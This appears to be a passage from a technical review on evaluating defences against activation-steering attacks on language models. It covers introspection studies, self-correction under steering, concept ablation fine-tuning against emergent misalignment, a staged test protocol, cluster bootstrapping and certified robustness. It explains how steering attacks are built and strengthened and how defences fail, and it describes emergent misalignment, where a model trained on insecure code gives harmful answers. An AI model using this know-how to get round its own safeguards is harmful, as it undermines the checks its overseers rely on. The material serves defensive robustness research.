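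A perturbation can also become harder to detect while its influence on the answer grows. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tested whether a model could tell which of five sentences an experimenter had perturbed by changing the model's activations. Every attention head in layer 3 identified the right sentence. Accuracy fell to 68% at layer 8 and averaged 37% over layers 20 to 31, but the logit lens showed the correct answer emerging gradually between layers 4 and 20. An experimenter who measured only the falling accuracy might have concluded that the network was discarding the perturbation.

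In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) give an example of a late reversal. They injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked whether it had noticed. The model normally said no, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the middle layers, which the final layers weakened. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections the model reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The prompt can therefore affect what the final layers suppress. If a defence relied on this kind of suppression, an attacker might be able to undo it with a few paragraphs of text.

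### From a trace to a causal test

A trace shows where two runs differ, but a difference may have no influence on the answer. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) compared three ways of finding the layers responsible when typos and similar errors cause a model to fail: how far the errors moved each layer's activations, how much restoring the clean activations (patching) helped, and how well a small trained adapter could repair the damage. Across five models, the first two measures identified the wrong layers for repair. Patching implicated early layers, but adapters placed there interfered with the processing of clean text, and the deepest layers were the best default placement. The study changed the input, but these measures could also mislead an experimenter who perturbs a model by adding a vector.

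The experimenter can test whether Δ matters at a given layer by restoring the clean activation there during the steered run, or by adding Δ there during a clean run. They can test for correction by looking for a component whose output opposes the vector and holding that output at its clean value. If the model then starts talking about London, that component was helping to correct the perturbation. Holding every later layer at its clean output would not work, because it would also stop the vector from influencing those layers.

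A negative result from this test is weaker evidence than a positive one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer can cause another to increase its effect to compensate. If holding one component fixed changes nothing, the network may have no correction mechanism, or a second component may have taken over the correction.

### How steering awareness rotates a vector

Fonseca Rivera and Africa's study of steering awareness combines a trace with causal tests. They added concept vectors at layer 28 of their detection-trained Gemma 2 9B and followed Δ to layer 41. They defined the detection direction as the average Δ at layer 41 over the training concepts. For 18 held-out concepts, the cosine between Δ and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41. The share of Δ's squared length along this direction grew from 4% to 56%.

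The vectors clearly rotate, but this measure doesn't show that they converge. Because the detection direction comes from layer 41, the cosine would be highest there even if the concepts were equally similar to one another at every layer. The average cosine between pairs of concepts at each layer would show whether the vectors converge.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also fitted a formula that predicts the shift at layer 41 directly from the injected vector:

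predicted Δ₄₁ = Av + b

The matrix A can rotate and stretch the vector, and b is the same for every concept. When fitted on 140 concepts, the prediction had a cosine of 0.85 with the true shift on 28 others. Just rescaling the injected vector gave 0.44, and using a constant vector gave 0.31. The 0.31 is hard to reconcile with the 0.75 above, because the best constant prediction should be the average shift, which is the detection direction. If 0.75 is the right baseline, the matrix adds less than the paper's comparison suggests.

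The causal test bypassed the intervening layers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa added the predicted shift directly at layer 41 and recorded the model's detection probability:

| Signal | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| Concept vector at layer 28, processed normally | 0.502 |
| Predicted shift at layer 41 | 0.503 |
| Original concept vector at layer 41 | 0.326 |
| Random vector of the same length at layer 41 | 0.309 |

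The predicted shift reproduces the effect of the whole process, but the original vector does not, so the later layers must transform the vector before the model can report it. The probability was already about 0.35 without an injection, yet the model made no false reports in the main clean trials, so these numbers are not detection rates. The experiment doesn't separate the shared direction from the rest of the predicted shift. Injecting the detection direction alone would show whether it is enough.

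No small group of attention heads seemed to be responsible for detection. Ablating the five most important heads at any one layer changed detection by less than 3%. Holding attention at its clean values in layers 29 and 30 lowered the detection probability for "anger" from 0.723 to 0.535, and extending this to layer 41 lowered it to 0.393. For "fear", holding attention in layers 29 and 30 raised the probability slightly, from 0.498 to 0.535, but extending this to layer 41 lowered it to 0.393. Detection appears to depend on attention spread over many layers, though three concepts are too few to say how evenly.

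Much of the mechanism existed before training. A similar formula predicted the final shift in the original model with a cosine of 0.79, compared with 0.83 in the trained model. But adding the original model's predicted shift to the trained model did not trigger detection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected an existing transformation towards an output that the model could report.

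This counts strongly against subspace removal, because the network reads the vector and passes on its effect. The network doesn't correct the vector either, since steering still changed these models' answers, and did so more often than before detection training. The paper suggests that the detection signal leads to a verbal report without feeding back into the stream to counteract the vector. Correction would require some layer to write against the vector in response to the signal.

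### Recovery partway through an answer

Correction can also happen between tokens, as the model processes the text it has already written. In experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, the steering vector was active at every token and clearly affected the first attempt at an answer. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began an explanation of probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again, and raised its relevance score from 0 to 75 out of 100. The second attempt still included an odd reference to Snell's law from optics.

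Each vector's strength was adjusted so that first attempts scored about 30 on average. Another language model scored the answers, counting a new attempt only when the text explicitly started over. Of 4,877 steered responses, 7.4% contained more than one attempt, and about half of these ended with a better one, which gives the 3.8% recovery rate mentioned earlier. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses from the models tested contained a new attempt. Recovery was most common at moderate strengths, because weak vectors left little to correct and strong ones made the text degenerate.

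McKenzie and colleagues found the 26 features linked to self-correction by comparing the model's activations on normal answers with those on answers shuffled between questions. Setting all 26 to zero during steering had a different effect from doing the same to random features:

| Condition | More than one attempt | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 chosen features ablated | 5.5% | 2.8% |
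| 26 random features ablated | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Repeated attempts fell by 25%, while the average score of first attempts barely changed (26.3 before, 27.4 after). The random features were active as often and as strongly as the chosen ones, so the fall isn't a general result of switching off 26 active features. However, the control used only three random sets, so the ranking method described earlier can't give a p-value below 1/4, even with 14,450 responses across the sets.

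The evidence from the 20 held-out questions is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The 30% to 45% fall in successful recovery holds only for the two subsets of features that the researchers ablated separately. With all 26 features ablated, the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a relative drop of 24%. Each condition had about 239 responses, so this is a drop from 12 recoveries to 9. Repeated attempts fell from 23 to 14. Both drops are in the same direction as the main result, but chance could easily account for either.

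Of the 26 features, 18 were more active on off-topic text and eight were more active on relevant text. Ablating either group reduced recovery, which is puzzling if the features only detect that an answer has gone off topic, because then only the first group should matter. Ablating all 26 still left about three-quarters of the repeated attempts, so most of what causes them lies outside these features.

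The model may correct itself partly by reading its own off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered copy of the model continue the off-topic openings of steered answers. The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of its restarts improved the answer. The visible text is therefore enough to prompt a restart, without the model detecting the vector. The active vector mainly makes it harder for the model to improve its answer after restarting.

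A further experiment examined how the model stays on topic after a restart. Continuations written under steering scored 8.7 with no preceding text and 30.4 after a relevant passage of similar length. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5, so relevant context explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from internal resistance, or from the model's correction being more helpful context than the relevant passage. Selection may also contribute, because the comparison used only episodes in which the restart had succeeded.

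These episodes rule out subspace removal for the vectors involved, but they are weaker evidence about the other 96% of responses, some of which may include unannounced recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues tried to count these with a second scoring method, but abandoned it after a human check in which responses it had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery averaged 3.3. They propose patching across layers as the next step towards finding the mechanism.

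### Training with a subspace projected out

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) deliberately removes a subspace, but only during training. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to control what a model learns from its training data. The paper's main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write code with security flaws also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

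Researchers first look for directions that represent the unwanted behaviour, for instance by taking the principal components of the change in activations that ordinary fine-tuning causes. They read the texts on which each component is most extreme and select the components whose texts seem related to misalignment, such as texts about violence or illegal activity. They then fine-tune the model again with these directions projected out. After this training, the model runs without the projection.

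CAFT with principal components reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Directions chosen by a researcher worked better than random directions or the largest ones. Training on fewer examples didn't explain the result, because the CAFT models were much less misaligned than ordinary models that wrote equally insecure code.

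The finished model has no projection, so its later layers may still read the removed directions wherever they did before fine-tuning. A low rate of misaligned answers therefore doesn't mean that the model would resist steering along one of those directions. kh4dien and colleagues also warn that the subspaces may be "leaky", meaning the model could learn the unwanted concept through directions that the projection misses.

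### Zero is not a neutral value

Projecting out a direction sets the activation's component along it to zero, and critics of CAFT object that zero has no special meaning there. If the component along a misalignment direction v averages −3 on ordinary text, setting it to zero adds 3v on average, which steers the model towards misalignment. During training, that could reduce misalignment in the finished model. If the steering already produces the misaligned behaviour, the model learns less of it from the data, and the steering's effect disappears when the steering stops. Researchers do this deliberately and call it preventative steering.

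The same concern applies to ablation in general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for a component's activation. A common alternative is mean ablation, which for a unit direction v with average component m gives

h' = h − (v·h − m)v

According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean ablation deletes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. It also keeps activations closer to their usual range than zero ablation does. Zero ablation is easier to justify for the features in the recovery experiment, because a sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on most text.

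In reply to the objection, Casademunt accepts that the choice of zero was arbitrary. She argues that any constant would stop the subspace from carrying information, but agrees that the choice of constant can influence what the model learns. She separates CAFT into two effects. Later layers receive the activation Ph instead of h, and earlier layers receive the gradient Pg instead of g, where P is the projection and g is the gradient backpropagated from the later layers.

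Her team tested the effects separately on the same two models. In the detached version, the projection still alters the activations, but the training procedure treats the subtracted part as a fixed number, so the full gradient passes back. The gradient-only version does the reverse. Calling the models A and B, the results were:

| Version | Later layers receive | Earlier layers receive | Model A | Model B |
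|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CAFT | Ph | Pg | Less misalignment | Less misalignment |
| Detached projection | Ph | g | Slightly worse than full CAFT | No reduction |
| Gradient only | h | Pg | Did not work | Most of the reduction |

The objection therefore seems to hold for model A, where changing the activations was enough. In model B, the benefit came mainly from blocking the gradient. The detached version may have failed there because the gradient kept pushing earlier layers to write into the subspace, while the projection hid the result throughout training. Once the projection was removed, later layers would then receive whatever had built up.

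A follow-up experiment replaced the projection with ordinary steering during training, using the average component along the CAFT directions. In model A, subtracting this average reduced misalignment, and zero ablation also subtracts it on average. In model B, adding the average reduced misalignment, so zero ablation would have shifted activations in the wrong direction. Casademunt says this is consistent with the steering explanation, but she did not check directly whether these vectors make the models more or less misaligned. The steering also had to be three to five times as strong as the average component to come close to the full effect, so a constant shift the size of that component does not fully explain the result, even in model A.

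Repeating CAFT with mean ablation would test this more directly, because it would remove the variation along each direction without shifting the average activation. If misalignment in model A then returned, the shift had suppressed it. Mean ablation is also a useful check when a tester ablates a direction in a defended model. If a behaviour disappears when the component is set to zero but survives when it is set to its mean, the model may not have needed the information in that direction, and the zero ablation may have worked as a steering attack.

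## Which combination of tests separates the explanations?

No single test separates the four explanations for a low attack success rate, because every test gives the same result under at least two of them. Researchers have not agreed on a protocol for combining the tests, but existing studies provide most of the components one would need.

### What each explanation predicts

In this table, "low" and "high" refer to the attack success rate on the defended model. All vectors except the re-estimated ones come from the untrained model.

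| Test | Genuine robustness | Subspace removal | Mismatched direction | Incoherent output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained vectors | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Held-out concepts | Low | Low if they overlap the trained subspace, otherwise high | Low if their directions also moved, otherwise high | Low |
| Re-estimated directions | Low | High if the estimate finds another usable direction, otherwise low | High | Low |
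| Effective orthogonal directions | Low | High | High, unless training changed the whole space | Low |
| Ordinary use of the concept | Intact | Impaired, unless other directions carry the concept | Intact | Usually intact without steering |
| Output quality under steering | Good | Good | Good | Poor |

Trained vectors can't separate the four explanations, since all of them predict that the vectors fail. Robustness and incoherent output can give the same results on every test except output quality, so a tester who skips that test can't distinguish them.

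Low success with re-estimated directions fits both robustness and removal. After training, early layers may still write the London component into the residual stream even though later layers no longer read it. The difference in means then points the same way as before, and the new vector fails just as the old one did. If training changed only layers after the one where the experimenter estimates the direction, the two vectors are identical. Separating the two explanations requires finding orthogonal directions that are effective.

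Subspace removal and a mismatched direction can give the same results on all six tests. Adding the re-estimated vector to the untrained model helps distinguish them. If the vector steers that model too, the direction was already usable before training, and the defence left it in place. If it has no effect there, training probably created a new direction for the concept.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before training, every kind of vector succeeds in 80% of trials. Two defences then give these attack success rates:

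| Test | Before training | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained vectors | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Held-out concepts | 80% | 30% | 8% |
| Re-estimated directions | 80% | 65% | 12% |
| Effective orthogonal directions | 80% | 78% | 15% |

Defence A lowers the success rate by 75 percentage points for trained vectors, 50 for held-out concepts, 15 for re-estimated directions and 2 for effective orthogonal directions. The protection almost disappears outside the trained subspace, as subspace removal predicts, whereas robustness would have lowered all four rates. Incoherent output doesn't explain these results either, because the model still gives coherent, steered answers to perturbations of the same norm. A rotation of the whole activation space would have made the old orthogonal vectors fail as well.

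The 30% success rate for held-out concepts is an average, so results for individual concepts would add to the evidence. For example, 60% of the concepts might have a success rate of 5% and the rest 67.5%. The case for removal would be stronger if the resistant concepts were those that overlap most with the trained subspace. The 65% shows that the network still has usable directions for the concepts. Adding the re-estimated vectors to the untrained model would help show whether training created these directions or left them unchanged.

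Defence B's protection carries over to all four kinds of vector, which is much better evidence of robustness. But garbled answers could produce the same four numbers, so the tester also needs to count correct answers. The tester needs to check that the model can still use the concepts in ordinary prompts as well, because training might have removed a subspace large enough to include the orthogonal directions. Finally, an attacker should search for new directions on the defended model.

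Even then, defence B does not meet the strict definition, because every successful attack within the budget is a counterexample. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks example by example instead of only by their averages. Suppose each kind of attack runs once on the same 100 questions. Together, the attacks could break as few as 15 questions if their successes overlap as much as possible, or as many as 40 if they never succeed on the same question. The four averages would be the same in either case.

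Carlini and colleagues also recommend increasing the perturbation budget until accuracy falls to the level of random guessing. The same test on activations can help expose subspace removal. If accuracy stays flat under trained vectors of any strength but drops quickly under orthogonal ones, the network has probably stopped using the trained subspace. A network that resists perturbations only up to a certain size should eventually fail under both kinds of vector.

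### Choices to fix beforehand

A tester who tries several norms, layers and scoring rules can usually find a combination that makes the defence look better than it is. The tester should therefore fix the perturbation budget, the layers, the rule for scaling norms, the outcome measure and the number of directions before seeing any results from the defended model.

The budget and the scaling rule have to be set together, because the same α can produce perturbations of very different sizes. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the 500 concept vectors have a mean length of 4,664 and a standard deviation of 982. At α = 4, a vector one standard deviation above the mean produces a perturbation about 53% longer than one a standard deviation below it. Giving every vector the same norm removes this difference, but concepts also differ in how easily they steer a model. McKenzie and colleagues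 found that using one strength for all features over-steered some and under-steered others. With a single strength, the share of responses with more than one attempt peaked at 2.7%, compared with 7.4% when they set the strength separately for each feature.

Calibrating each vector separately is reasonable if the tester does it on the untrained model and then keeps the strengths fixed. McKenzie and colleagues recalibrated after fine-tuning so that first attempts would be equally poor in every version of the model. That suited their question of how well the models recover from a poor start. In a robustness test, recalibrating would hide differences in robustness, because a more resistant model would receive stronger perturbations.

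The choice of layer can also change the outcome. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained and tested their detector a quarter of the way through Gemma 2 9B, it gave a false positive in every clean trial. At half depth, it detected 98% of the vectors. A claim therefore needs tests at the layer it covers or, if it covers the whole network, at several layers, including some that training never perturbed.

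A behaviour may depend on more than one direction, so the number of directions matters. Wang and colleagues define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour, beyond which adding more brings little or no improvement. They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, although several distinct directions worked about equally well. When the models were instructed to refuse everything, even five directions did not reliably control their refusals of harmless requests.

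A tester who removes a single direction could therefore mistake an incomplete attack for a robust model. But ablating three or five directions on Qwen2.5-3B began to make the answers incoherent, which lowered the attack's measured success. A robustness test should choose its attack settings on a validation set and measure the results on a separate test set, as Wang and colleagues did with the layer and strength for additive steering.

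Counting three outcomes works better than counting one: correct answers, answers that do what the attacker intended, and everything else, including gibberish. The prompts should also be worded the same for every model, because wording alone can change the results. McKenzie and colleagues raised Llama-3.3-70B's recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%, without any training, by telling it to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting.

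### The order of the tests

1. Set aside the held-out concepts before training and fix the five choices.
2. Try every vector on the untrained model, and keep those that change its behaviour while the answers stay coherent.
3. Train the defended model and a matched control.
4. Without steering, ask both models ordinary questions about the trained and held-out concepts.
5. Add the trained vectors.
6. Add the held-out vectors, and report how much of each lies in the trained subspace.
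7. Estimate the directions again on the defended model, and try the new vectors on both it and the untrained model.
8. Add the effective orthogonal directions.
9. Search for new attacks on the defended model at a range of strengths.

Every steering step includes a check of output quality. The ordinary questions come early because they are quick to run and can reveal a broken model. The search comes last so that the attacker can use everything learned from the earlier tests. A failure at step 6 is enough to reject a broad claim of robustness, but the later steps are needed to find out why the defence failed.

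Step 2 screens out vectors that never worked well. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steering is less effective when the prompt pairs used to build a vector produce differences that point in inconsistent directions. Random orthogonal directions are particularly likely to fail. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) combined steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment with random perpendicular directions. This changed the effect of steering by only 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations, averaged over ten random directions.

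The tester should select vectors using one set of questions and measure the starting success rate on another. Some vectors will be selected by luck and do worse on new questions even if the model hasn't changed, and that drop could be mistaken for protection. Re-estimated vectors don't exist until after training, so for them step 2 checks the estimation method instead.

### A matched control without perturbations

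Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to steering even if the training includes no perturbations. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* built refusal ablation into the weights of five models and then trained them further. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the ablation's effect on average, while a form of reinforcement learning removed 2%. The training reversed 0.4% of the original weight change, so the models recovered their old behaviour mainly through other weight changes.

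The matched control is a second copy of the untrained model, fine-tuned on the same questions and answers for the same number of steps, but without the added vectors. Suppose attack success is 80% on the untrained model, 70% on the control and 5% on the defended model. Fine-tuning alone then accounts for 10 points of the fall, and adding the vectors during training accounts for the other 65. The control also helps interpret the results on ordinary questions. If both models lose 10 points on questions about London, the loss probably comes from the fine-tuning data, so there is less reason to suspect that the defence removed the concept.

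This control is easy to build when the defence trains a model to answer correctly despite a vector, because the right answer is the same without the vector. Detection training is harder to match, because "yes, I detect an injection" becomes false when the vector is missing. Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute part of their models' lost resistance to fine-tuning itself, but they had no such control to measure how much. They also reduced the fine-tuning of Gemma 2 9B to 90% of its full strength after training. The model still detected every vector and its mathematics score rose from 13.0% to 33.2%, so at least part of the damage was unnecessary for detection.

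A third copy, trained with random perturbations of the same norm, can show whether the choice of vectors matters. Casper and colleagues included such a model in their comparison. Existing models are weaker controls because they differ in many ways at once. *Steerable by Design* compares its 3-billion-parameter model with other open models, and its 400-million-parameter model with one that matches it in training recipe and size. The second comparison is better evidence that the design causes the difference.

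### Resample concepts, not prompts

Suppose a test adds each of 50 held-out vectors while the model answers 20 questions, for 1,000 trials. If the Paris vector works on one question, it will probably work on most of the others, so the 20 trials with Paris provide much less information than 20 trials with different concepts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which results within a group are perfectly correlated and the whole group counts as one observation.

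The design effect, a standard formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, measures how much this matters:

1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of trials per concept and ρ is the correlation between those trials. With n = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 10.5, so the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. For an attack success rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 9.

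The tester can use a cluster bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval without estimating ρ. This means drawing 50 concepts at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeping all the trials for each one. The tester then calculates the fall in attack success between the untrained and defended models. The process is repeated 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. A hierarchical bootstrap, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes as more conservative, also resamples the questions within each concept.

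The size of the correction varies between studies. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, resampling 200 groups of six related comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling the comparisons separately. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), the intervals became about 50% wider.

This method needs a reasonable number of concepts, especially when outcomes are rare. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum for a related method. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which had 20 test items, resampling raised one p-value from 0.025 to 0.18. The paper attributes this to a small share of resamples that contained almost no variation in harmful answers. An effective defence makes successful attacks rare, so a test with 20 concepts could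 easily have the same problem.

Concepts may not be independent either. The vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* have an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but the standard deviation is 0.28, about twenty times what random directions would give in that space. Some pairs therefore point in similar directions, and a defence that blocks the concept Paris may also block Rome. Resampling whole categories, such as cities, would account for this but leave fewer groups to resample. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used prompts built from three or four templates, which presented a similar choice, and reported intervals based on both templates and items.

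None of these intervals covers the variation between training runs. To measure that variation, the tester has to train the defended model and the control several times each.

### What the tests and certificates cannot prove

A finite set of failed attacks can't prove that every attack within the budget will fail. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, one minus the attack success rate is an upper limit on the robustness of models that make discrete decisions. If 5% of attacks succeed, the model's robustness is at most 95%, and a better attack could show that it is much lower.

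*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how to look for better attacks, using thirteen published defences as examples. The researchers read each paper and studied the code to work out why the defence might fail, then based their attacks on those ideas. They claim that a strong adaptive test is needed to show the value of the techniques behind the defences, not that the techniques are worthless.

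A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the output. Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain it. The system adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. For noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, give the certified radius as

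R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common class and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 1.28σ.

Applying this to steering would be difficult. In a 4,096-dimensional activation, this kind of noise typically has a length of 64σ, about fifty times the certified radius. To certify a budget of 4, the network would have to choose the same class 90% of the time under noise of length 200.

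The certificate also applies only to the kind of perturbation it was computed for. Zhang and colleagues certify image classifiers against two kinds of change to generated images, small shifts in the image generator's input vector and flips in a limited number of attributes. A radius for one gives no guarantee against the other. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies text classifiers against a limited number of changed words, and that certificate likewise gives no guarantee against an added vector.

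Subspace removal can earn a certificate of its own. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, project images onto a small subspace before smoothing and classifying them. If the columns of K are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that remain, the certificate covers every perturbation δ for which

‖Kᵀδ‖ ≤ R

With R = 1, the certificate covers a perturbation of length 100 in the removed directions, but not one of length 2 in the remaining directions. It guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same. A classifier that gives every image the same label would have an unlimited certified radius, so the tester must also check that the answers are correct.
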